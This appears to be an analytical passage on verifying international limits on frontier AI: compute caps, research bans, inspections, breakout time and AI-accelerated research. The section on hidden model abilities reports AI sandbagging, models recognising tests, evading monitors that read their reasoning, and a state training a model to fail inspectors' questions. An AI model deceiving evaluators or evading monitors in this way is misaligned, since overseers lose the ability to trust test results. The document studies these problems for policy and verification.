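A method that works on eight chips may be worth little until someone has tried it on thousands. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how much the benefit of a new method depends on the size of the training run. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found a combined gain of only about eightfold. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested raised the total to about 76-fold.

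They attribute most of the gap to methods that help more as training runs grow. The main example is the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the size of their runs. They extrapolated a total gain of about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. Most of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

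If this is right, limiting a project's computation also limits how much it gains from the methods it copies. The project may also overlook good new methods, because their benefits hardly show in small experiments. Some methods, however, help at every size. Epoch AI cites layer normalisation, a way of keeping the numbers inside a network within a steady range, which sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in common use.

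How much protection the need for scale gives depends on how much compute a method needs before its benefits appear. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is now small. Sixteen H100s at half their peak rate would finish it in 19 days, and 10,000 in about three-quarters of an hour. The need for scale would therefore stop a university group long before it stopped a government with a hidden data centre. If the next important method showed its value only at 10^26 FLOP, one test would take almost eight months on 10,000 H100s and less than five days on the 500,000 in the *AI 2040* scenario.

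Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had under 30 million parameters, so their figures for larger runs are extrapolations. The study also did not cover the reasoning methods that developers have relied on since 2023. The results weaken the claim that know-how alone can defeat a cap, but they provide much less evidence that a cap is safe from a covert project with both know-how and a substantial stock of chips.

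### How quickly others catch up

The lag between closed and open-weight models is one measure of how fast capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the true gaps may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

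Other measures also give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. The gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see.

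Open models trail the frontier by a few months, so anyone can soon download something close to it, and no treaty could get the copies back. But this lag is a poor measure of what know-how can achieve without chips, because the companies that release these models have large data centres. An AI limit would stop them from training successors. It would also stop the frontier from advancing, and a state that catches up by copying cannot surpass the models it copies.

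The same is true of model extraction, in which a developer puts many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models. They also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way.

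That second conclusion is harder to assess, since the committees relied partly on classified briefings. Extraction can't fully explain DeepSeek-V3, since DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for the model, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. The main lesson for an AI limit is that a covert project could learn from any permitted model it could query. This would harm the compliant party most if its models were the better ones and remained open to the public.

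Running AI is also getting much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, perhaps because companies charge a premium until competitors arrive.

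The 13-fold yearly fall is in the price of using models, so it does not mean that training needs 13 times less computation each year. Prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips. Even so, if half of the yearly fall (on a logarithmic scale) came from using less computation, a covert project could do the same work after a year with about 28 per cent of the chips. This saving matters most if the work is AI research.

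### Policing research

Chip controls would leave a lot of research untouched, so much depends on the MIRI draft's ban on the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft's lead author, Aaron Scher, examines how governments could check compliance. It lists 28 mechanisms, some aimed at finding secret projects and others at monitoring known companies, checking what declared chips are doing, or keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. A few, such as public warnings from national leaders, would support an agreement without verifying anything.

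Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to do the most to expose secret projects. An American programme for reporting securities fraud pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this programme and add asylum for informants' families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search suspect sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand such searches, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

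Known companies are easier to watch. Under the draft, OpenAI might become a company that only builds products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors working inside it to check that it does. The United States has had resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Auditors could not read every line of code, so Scher would have AI systems screen it for forbidden research and report only what bears on compliance. The auditors would then need to be sure that the AI had screened all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

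The draft would allow larger training runs to use only approved methods, based on a list of all the major methods known when the agreement began. Developers would submit their code, and inspectors would check it against the list, probably with software. This would keep a cheater from developing a method in secret and then testing it on a large declared cluster, but it wouldn't stop a cheater with enough hidden chips to do the testing itself.

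Governments could also focus on researchers. The leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and one MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important people stopped working on frontier research, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present rate. If efficiency now triples every year, then after ten years a training run at the cap would achieve what would have taken about 59,000 times as much computation when the agreement was signed. At a third of that rate, with efficiency tripling every three years, it would be about 39 times as much. Scher thinks criminal penalties and stigma would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

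Both guesses are more plausible for people who fear prosecution than for people whose government has asked them to break the rules. A state running a covert project could promise its researchers immunity and give them cover jobs. It would find it harder to explain why dozens of its best-known researchers were never available for interview, but it could recruit less famous ones. Penalties would therefore slow the world's research much more reliably than they would slow a state's secret programme, which is what the realist objection is about.

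The ban's scope is also hard to define. MIRI's researchers admit that they do not yet have a good working definition of restricted research. A broad definition would catch harmless work in statistics and software, while a narrow one would let people evade the ban by describing the same experiment differently. Scher leaves the question aside and is uncertain overall how easy verification would be.

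### When AI agents do the research

Most of these controls depend on a secret project needing rare human experts. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research, such a project needs only computing power. A government could run as many copies of these systems as its chips allowed. The copies would have no colleagues abroad and no reason to seek asylum, so the interviews and whistleblower rewards would apply mainly to the technicians and officials around them.

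AI systems that do research would be easier to monitor than human researchers in one respect, because people have fewer moral and legal objections to constant surveillance of software. Inspectors could scan everything that models write on declared chips for signs of forbidden research, or allow only approved models to run on those chips. But users might disguise the research as something else, and because a model can run on few chips, inspectors would have to scan nearly all of them. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, since a cheater could use them both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas.

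A shortage of chips could still hold such a project back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can substitute research labour for computing power, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour substitutes well for computing power, so a covert project could make up for the shortage with more or better AI researchers. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and finds that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra computing power. The data are too limited to settle which model is right. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power, but they find that AI is contributing more to its own improvement, which could shorten the breakout time.

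Another way to keep automated AI researchers out of covert projects is to stop capable models from spreading. Scher suggests restricting the release of weights and improving security at AI companies, but doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. Covert projects may not need to steal weights if open-weight models stay three to ten months behind closed ones, because a model that can do AI research will then be available to download within a year of the first closed one. An agreement signed before that open model is released could keep such models scarce, but the parties to a later agreement would have to assume that every covert project had them.

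### Publishing research or keeping it secret

*AI 2040* lets AI research continue and considers three arrangements for who sees the results. Under the one it recommends, companies publish nearly all their algorithms and experiments but keep the weights and some of the data secure. Under filtered disclosure, research takes place inside guarded sites, and auditors release edited reports. Under strict secrecy, researchers and auditors live on site and send out almost nothing.

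The team's rough estimates show what each arrangement would give away:

| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked to covert projects | Safety-relevant information available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered disclosure | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Strict secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the computation spent on training. A covert project gets the first half by learning the methods and the second by stealing the weights, so the total is the average of the two leakage rates. For full publication, the rates are 67 and 10 per cent, which average about 38 per cent. The team members say they are not security experts, and their figures are best treated as informed guesses.

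Weights leak less than algorithms partly because they are much larger. The plan would limit the information leaving the research data centres to about a megabyte a second. A few pages describing a new algorithm would pass through in a fraction of a second, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than eleven days even if it used the entire connection. Everything sent out would also go into a public record.

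The authors accept the 38 per cent because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Governments would have to decide which models and methods were safe, and if the research were secret, they would depend on advice from the companies they regulated or a small group of auditors. Publication would let outside scientists check the reasoning. It would also make inventing better algorithms less profitable, since competitors could copy them at once.

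Publishing research also helps the compliant party, because that party would know whatever a covert project learned from published work and could use it on far more chips than the covert project has. A ban on research would leave less for anyone to copy, but if a covert project made its own discovery, nobody else would have it or know what to look for.

The leakage estimates are also why the authors want progress to come mainly from chips. If 80 per cent of progress came from training computation and only 20 per cent from algorithms and data, the same leakage rates would give covert projects about 21 per cent of the total under full publication, less than they would get under filtered disclosure with the original even split. Where better software is unavoidable, the authors would steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy or that work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues'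 results suggest that some improvements do work only at large scale, though favouring them would hinder a large covert project less than a small one.

One critic objects that the plan would not stop someone from discovering a fundamentally more efficient way for machines to learn. Its proponents reply that it includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress, but they concede that such a discovery would be immediately available to any covert project and could not be undone. If it cut the computation needed for dangerous AI a thousandfold, 10,000 hidden chips would be as useful as ten million had been. Governments have time to tighten the rules when known methods improve steadily, but a sudden improvement might leave them with a cap that no longer restrained anyone prepared to cheat.

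## Observing what software can do, and what inspectors would learn

Better methods can make a cap on computation obsolete, so inspectors might prefer to check what AI models can do. Dodge and Hochberg think this is hopeless. They write that the visibility requirement is "impossible to meet with AI", since the same model can write legal briefs and phishing emails without any visible change.

That example is about how people use a model. Inspectors could also examine the model itself, or the inputs used to build it, such as chips, electricity and staff. Each kind of inspection requires different access, and Dodge and Hochberg's argument is much stronger against some kinds than others.

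### Inputs, models and uses

Inputs are the easiest to observe because most are physical. But they are only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and they become less accurate as methods improve.

A model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Nobody can tell what the model can do by reading its parameters, so an inspector has to run it on tests. The inspector also has to confirm that the file is the one the developer really uses, and Baker and colleagues think this second step is most of the work of verification. Once inspectors can establish which models, data and code ran on the chips, they can apply whatever tests the agreement requires, so the same equipment could be used for many different rules.

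How a model is used is the hardest thing to observe. The weights stay the same from one job to the next, and only the user's request changes. Each token takes the same amount of computation whether it belongs to a contract or to a program for breaking into a bank, so a power meter would show no difference. An inspector would have to read the requests and the answers, which would include private correspondence, business plans and perhaps military plans.

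Dodge and Hochberg are therefore right about use, but a cap on training does not depend on how a model will be used. The MIRI draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP, whether a hospital or an army wants the result, much as a limit on the number of missiles works without anyone knowing where they are aimed. Their example is a strong objection to a treaty that bans only military AI, or one that permits a powerful model but prohibits some of its uses.

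### How a model's abilities can stay hidden

A developer can know what a model can do long before anyone else does. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. An inspector with perfect records of Anthropic's chips would have known that the company had trained a large model, but not that the model could find these flaws.

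Even testers with access may see only part of a model's abilities. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI about three weeks before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio pointed this out, OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so someone who tested only those would have seen only what OpenAI let the model do, which is less than it could do. SecureBio also had a version with no biological safeguards, but only because OpenAI chose to provide it, which a government with something to hide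 would not do.

Testers can correct for open refusals by counting them as successes. OpenAI does this in some of its biology tests, which gives an upper bound on the model's ability, according to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*. This does not help against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly while appearing to try.

Sandbagging is possible only if a model can tell a test from ordinary work, and there are signs that models increasingly can. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being tested, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had already raised this concern. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive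 behaviour, said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about that model's alignment, according to the newsletter Transformer. OpenAI admitted that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". An update to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

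This evidence weakens what an inspector can infer from a poor result, though it doesn't show that a model has hidden an ability from its developer. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row. If its true success rate were 1 per cent, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of this happening, so the inspector would normally conclude that the rate was lower. That conclusion no longer follows if the model behaves differently under test. A state could also produce the difference on purpose, by training its model to do badly on anything that looked like an inspector's question.

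Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't. Tests can therefore show that a state has built a forbidden capability more easily than they can show that it hasn't. This is a strong reason to base an AI limit on inputs and use tests as a supplement, even though a cap on computation leaves loopholes.

### Missile silos and fermenters

Whether inspectors look at inputs or at models, they need to separate what is forbidden from what is allowed. In a 2023 study, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, on whose work Daley draws, compared how hard this is for 24 military technologies. They used two scales, distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses) and integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology).

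When a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is also widely integrated, close inspection is dangerous for the inspected state because the same equipment or building is involved in so much else. Vaynman and Volpe found that states had almost never managed to limit a technology with both problems.

A missile silo is easy to identify because it is large, stays in place and has no civilian purpose, and inspecting it reveals little about the rest of the economy. A fermenter is harder to inspect because it can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors might learn commercial secrets from the factory around it. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system. Daley cautions that ordinary politics contributed to this, including disputes over export controls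 and defensive research, but the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

A technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart can still be controlled if it has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but states have accepted inspectors in such plants because an inspector there learns little about tanks, aircraft or the wider economy.

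The main ingredients of AI fall roughly as follows on the two scales. These placements are a matter of judgement, and Vaynman and Volpe's study left out components such as microprocessors.

| Object | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Easily | Very little |
| Fermenter | Hardly | Widely, in civilian industry |
| Large cluster of AI chips | The cluster is visible, but its purpose is not | Widely, and increasingly |
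| Model weights | Hardly, since one file serves both | Widely, wherever the model is in use |
| Algorithms | Hardly, and the object itself is easy to conceal | Very widely |

Weights and algorithms are at least as hard to verify as the fermenter. Daley puts large clusters of training chips somewhere between silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is hard to hide, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once.

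Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to be among the technologies that states cannot limit, and suggested agreements about behaviour instead. They had military AI systems in mind. A cap that applies to everyone removes the need to distinguish an army's training run from a company's, although inspectors still have to distinguish training from ordinary use. The cap does not solve the problem of integration, because an inspector at a large data centre would be close to many secrets whatever the treaty covered.

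Positions on these scales can change. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in silos and launched its big space rockets from well-known sites, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Governments could similarly confine large training runs to sites used for nothing else. This would be expensive because companies could no longer move chips between training and serving customers.

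### How inspections can prevent a deal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer the danger of revealing secrets as a general explanation of why states rarely limit their arms. They argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could reassure its rival by letting it inspect, though states seldom do. With enough access, the rival would see any breach at once, so neither would need to trust the other.

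In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two rivals could always find a deal that suited both, even if a cheater could arm very fast and its victim would be slow to respond. Under perfect monitoring, the victim would start responding when the cheater started arming, just as it would have without a deal, and until then both would have saved the cost of the race.

The result seems to answer the fear of breakout only if complying leaves a state as ready to respond as it would otherwise have been. An AI limit might not meet that condition, because a state that had dispersed its researchers and closed its chip factories would respond more slowly than one that had been racing all along.

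Real inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons, for example, also learn how to attack the base. Any deal therefore has to let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

The payoffs used earlier show how these can conflict. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, a state gains nothing by cheating if inspectors have at least a 50 per cent chance of catching it in time. Let *x* be that chance, and suppose the access inspectors need also raises what the inspecting state would get by abandoning the deal from 1 to 1 + *sx*, where *s* measures how valuable the exposed secrets are. The inspecting state will keep the deal only if 1 + *sx* is no more than 3. If *s* is 2.5, *x* can be as high as 0.8, so any value from 0.5 to 0.8 meets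 both requirements. If *s* is 5, *x* cannot exceed 0.4, so no level of inspection meets both, even though each state would get 3 from an honest deal and only 1 without it.

A deal can fail in this way even if neither government plans to cheat. One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, inspectors could not reassure the world that the programmes had stopped, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

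Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections because it needed to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard. Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

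Coe and Vaynman claim only that this trade-off accounts for a substantial share of arms control failures, and three historical settings cannot prove that it explains most of them. For AI, the evidence suggests that a refusal to admit inspectors is a weaker sign of a government's intentions than Dodge and Hochberg would probably assume. A Chinese government planning to cheat would refuse, but one that meant to comply might also refuse because it feared exposing its other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for closed states, where inspectors could learn about corruption, dissent or the condition of the army as well as weapons. American companies would also have many secrets to protect, and the most valuable would be in the buildings that inspectors wanted to enter.

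### Better monitoring as better spying

Daley partly accepts the hope that technology will let inspectors see more while intruding less. Satellites, sensors and automated analysis can replace some visits, but the analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records.

If a thousand data centres each sent only a yes or a no every day to report whether they had kept the rules, they would send 365,000 answers a year. If every answer were yes, the answers themselves would reveal almost nothing, but late or missing ones might reveal which sites were unreliable. More detailed reports could show how often a laboratory ran experiments. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, hiring records and shipments of parts to estimate when the next model was due, or how fast the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. It could also store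 the data until it had better AI to analyse them, so a cautious government has to judge a disclosure by what its rival may be able to infer years later.

Daley thinks this could set off a vicious circle. A government that fears what a rival might infer releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Better analysis removes some of that doubt but makes each piece of data more revealing. The government then becomes more guarded and its rival asks for still more access, so a technically better monitor can make an agreement less likely.

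This argument is about incentives, and there is no AI agreement on which to test it. It is also weaker for some data than for others. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that AI companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical figures, such as how capability depends on computation, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. A treaty would need figures for particular sites and training runs, which are much more sensitive.

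### Three inspections or seven

No arrangement would remove all doubt, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides had other disagreements, but they never agreed on a number of inspections, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

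Daley points out that neither number of yearly inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. Suppose, for illustration, that there were fifty suspicious tremors a year and that inspectors chose among them at random. A country that held one secret test a year for ten years would have had a 46 per cent chance of being caught at least once with three inspections a year, and a 78 per cent chance with seven. Scientists can calculate these percentages, but whether 46 per cent is enough isn't a scientific question.

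Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of nuclear verification on whom Daley relies, argues that governments decide politically what counts as "adequate" verification, within limits set by the technical evidence. They can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a country could weaken the tremor from a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go right for the cheater and called any remaining possibility of cheating unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be and what would happen to a country that was caught.

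Negotiators would have the same dispute over an AI limit. They would have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how soon and with what probability. The deterrence formulas require values for *T* and *S*, and people who disagree about China or superintelligence will choose very different ones. Anyone who wants to block a treaty can keep describing new ways to cheat and demand that inspectors rule out each one, though some of those demands will expose real defects. Dodge and Hochberg never say how much confidence would satisfy them, so it is hard to know whether any inspection system could.

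Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. In their view, hawks can block agreements mainly because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. If inspections exposed fewer secrets, governments could allow more of them, and hawks would have weaker grounds for objecting. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since secrecy creates doubt and politicians decide how to interpret it. Vaynman has since written a book that gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can sometimes make arms control possible.

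### Showing compliance without showing secrets

Daley proposes two remedies. The first, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Designers would test how much the system leaked when a rival asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could do this for a whole treaty against a determined state. Filtering also would not affect what intelligence agencies learned by other means.

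Daley's second remedy is to test claims about cheating before people use them for political ends. Experts trusted by both sides would try out agreed methods of evasion, repeat one another's work and publish how uncertain the results were, while keeping the methods secret. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing the system that now monitors nuclear tests, much of that time before a treaty existed. AI is developing too fast for such a long process, so Daley wants short rounds of testing that begin now, unofficially if necessary. He expects the two remedies to slow the vicious circle rather than end it.

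Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about keeping secrets safe. In their designs, computers rather than foreign inspectors would examine the sensitive material and report only whether the developer's declarations were true. They describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance, three technical and three based on people, so that a cheater would have to defeat all six. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices required do not exist yet, and the methods cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months. They also warn that confirming a model's score on a safety test does not show that the test measures the right danger.

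In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers reached a similarly cautious view in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They begin by turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. "This training run used fewer than 10^24 FLOP" is specific enough to verify, unlike "this model is safe". They then discuss checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They report that these methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of governments and industry.

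Experts from the two rival countries can therefore agree on what to build, which counts against the view that verification is impossible in principle. But they do not say the technology is ready. Until it is, human inspectors would have to do its work, and they would learn the most secrets.

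## Breakout speed and the cheater's gain before detection

The number of inspections needed each year depends on what a cheater could accomplish before others stopped it. Arms control specialists express part of this as a breakout time, a term best known from the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

### Breakout time in the Iran talks

During the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, US Secretary of State John Kerry promised to lengthen Iran's breakout time from about two months to at least a year. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) explains that he meant the time Iran would need, in an all-out rush, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, around 25 kilograms. Ernest Moniz, who helped negotiate the deal as energy secretary, says the deal did extend breakout time to at least a year and that inspections would have given early warning of a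 rush.

Whether a one-year breakout time is long enough depends on how fast other countries can react. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* compares breakout time with the time needed for detection and prevention, and treats a year as enough because the United States was comfortable with that figure. If Iran could make bomb material faster than inspectors could notice, it would in effect already have a nuclear weapons capability.

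Under an AI limit, breakout time is how long a cheater would need to get from the permitted level to a capability that changes the balance of power. This is much harder to estimate than breakout time for a nuclear weapon. Physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows which AI capability would change the balance, or how much computation it would take.

### The protection test

An AI limit protects the compliant party if

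breakout time > detection lag + response time,

or if the cheater gains little before the response takes effect. In terms of the earlier calculation about war, a gain is little if it stays below *c*/*k*, the point at which the stronger side would profit from attacking or threatening to attack.

In the opening example, detection takes nine months and the response takes another six. If the breakout time were one year, the cheater would have the forbidden capability for three months before the response took effect. The compliant party would be safe only if the cheater couldn't do much with it in that time.

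Even weak inspection can pass the test if breakout is slow enough. A detection lag of two years is acceptable if breakout takes five years, but a lag of two months is too long if breakout takes one month. The test does not address whether the rival is tempted to cheat, which depends on the conditions for repeated play. All three times are estimates, so a careful government would want a wide margin.

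### How long a forbidden training run would take

Suppose a covert project wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap in the MIRI draft. Assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated peak, since chips in a large cluster spend some of their time waiting for data. The run then takes

10^27 / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

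With 500,000 hidden chips, the number in the *AI 2040* scenario, this would take about 58 days. With 10,000 chips, the bottom of the MIRI researcher's range, it would take about eight years.

Better methods shorten both. The table assumes that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, and that the project uses the best methods available on the day it starts.

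| Start of the run | 500,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 58 days | 7.9 years |
| In one year | 19 days | 2.6 years |
| In two years | 6 days | 11 months |
| In three years | 2 days | 3.5 months |

The smaller project should therefore wait, because it would finish about eight years from now if it started immediately, but less than three years from now if it started in two years. If a ban on research slowed the threefold gain to once every three years, the smaller project could finish in about five and a half years at the earliest. The larger project should start at once, because waiting a year would shorten its work by only 39 days.

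A small project can be riskier for the cheater than a large one because, although fewer people know about it, they have more time to talk. If each person again has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of exposing the project, fifty people working for eight years have an 86 per cent chance of exposing it, while 500 people working for 58 days have only a 33 per cent chance. But the larger project would also have to obtain and install half a million chips in secret.

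### Why one finished run is not yet an advantage

The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that Iran's breakout time counted only the time needed to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb. To build a usable weapon, Iran would also have had to turn the gas into powder and then a metal core, surround the core with explosives, and fit the package into a missile. Crisis Group estimates that these steps would have taken another six to 18 months.

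A covert AI project would also need time before and after its final training run. Developers test many ideas before they commit to a large run, and some runs fail. If experiments and failed runs used nine times as much computation as the final run, the 58 days would become 19 months. The developers would then have to train the model further for particular jobs, test it, and put it to use, for example in a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory.

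Cheaters would also need chips to run the model. Suppose that it needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token, that chips are a tenth as efficient at running it as at training it, and that each copy produces 50 tokens a second. A project with 10,000 chips could then run about 4,000 copies at once, and one with 500,000 chips could run about 200,000. The larger project could use its model on a large scale as soon as it was ready, while the smaller one would have the equivalent of a single company's technical staff.

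Unlike a nuclear bomb, which does not help anyone design the next one, a finished AI model can help write code, run experiments and train its successor. A single training run may therefore give its owner little immediate power but speed up all the development that follows.

### How high the cap sits

Breakout time is shorter when the permitted level is closer to the dangerous one. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the effort of enriching it to the 90 per cent used in weapons, so a country that stopped at 20 per cent would be much closer to a bomb than it looked. Iran's breakout time therefore lengthened when it stopped enriching to that level and diluted or converted the 20 per cent uranium it had. The 2015 deal limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent.

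One proposal for an AI pause, which appeared shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, copies this design. It would set the cap low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, even though that would rule out some things that are harmless in themselves. An AI counts as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The target is long because estimates of the time needed are poor, and the proposal's author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months.

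The cap would also change. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority running the pause could order the most capable permitted model destroyed and fall back to an older one. It could also reduce the number of chips anyone may hold, so a strong permitted model with few chips might give the same breakout time as a weaker one with twice as many.

The proposal's author thinks that, at the current pace, AI that can fully improve itself is only one to two years away, so a freeze at today's frontier would miss the target. The author would therefore probably destroy the weights of the most advanced models. But nobody can destroy open-weight models, which the author puts six to eight months behind the frontier. Going back that far would leave 18 to 32 months of work at the leading companies' pace, which barely reaches the target. Most of the protection would have to come from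 preventing a cheater from working at that pace.

### How much AI speeds up research

AI that helps with AI research also shortens breakout time. The best evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

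According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the main benchmark to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

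If a project needed two years to break out at the old pace, it would need about 17 months at 1.4 times that pace, a little over a year at 1.9 times and less than nine months at 2.8 times. If detection and response together took 15 months, the same limit would pass the test only on the lowest of these estimates. An estimate made at signing would not stay accurate for long either. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

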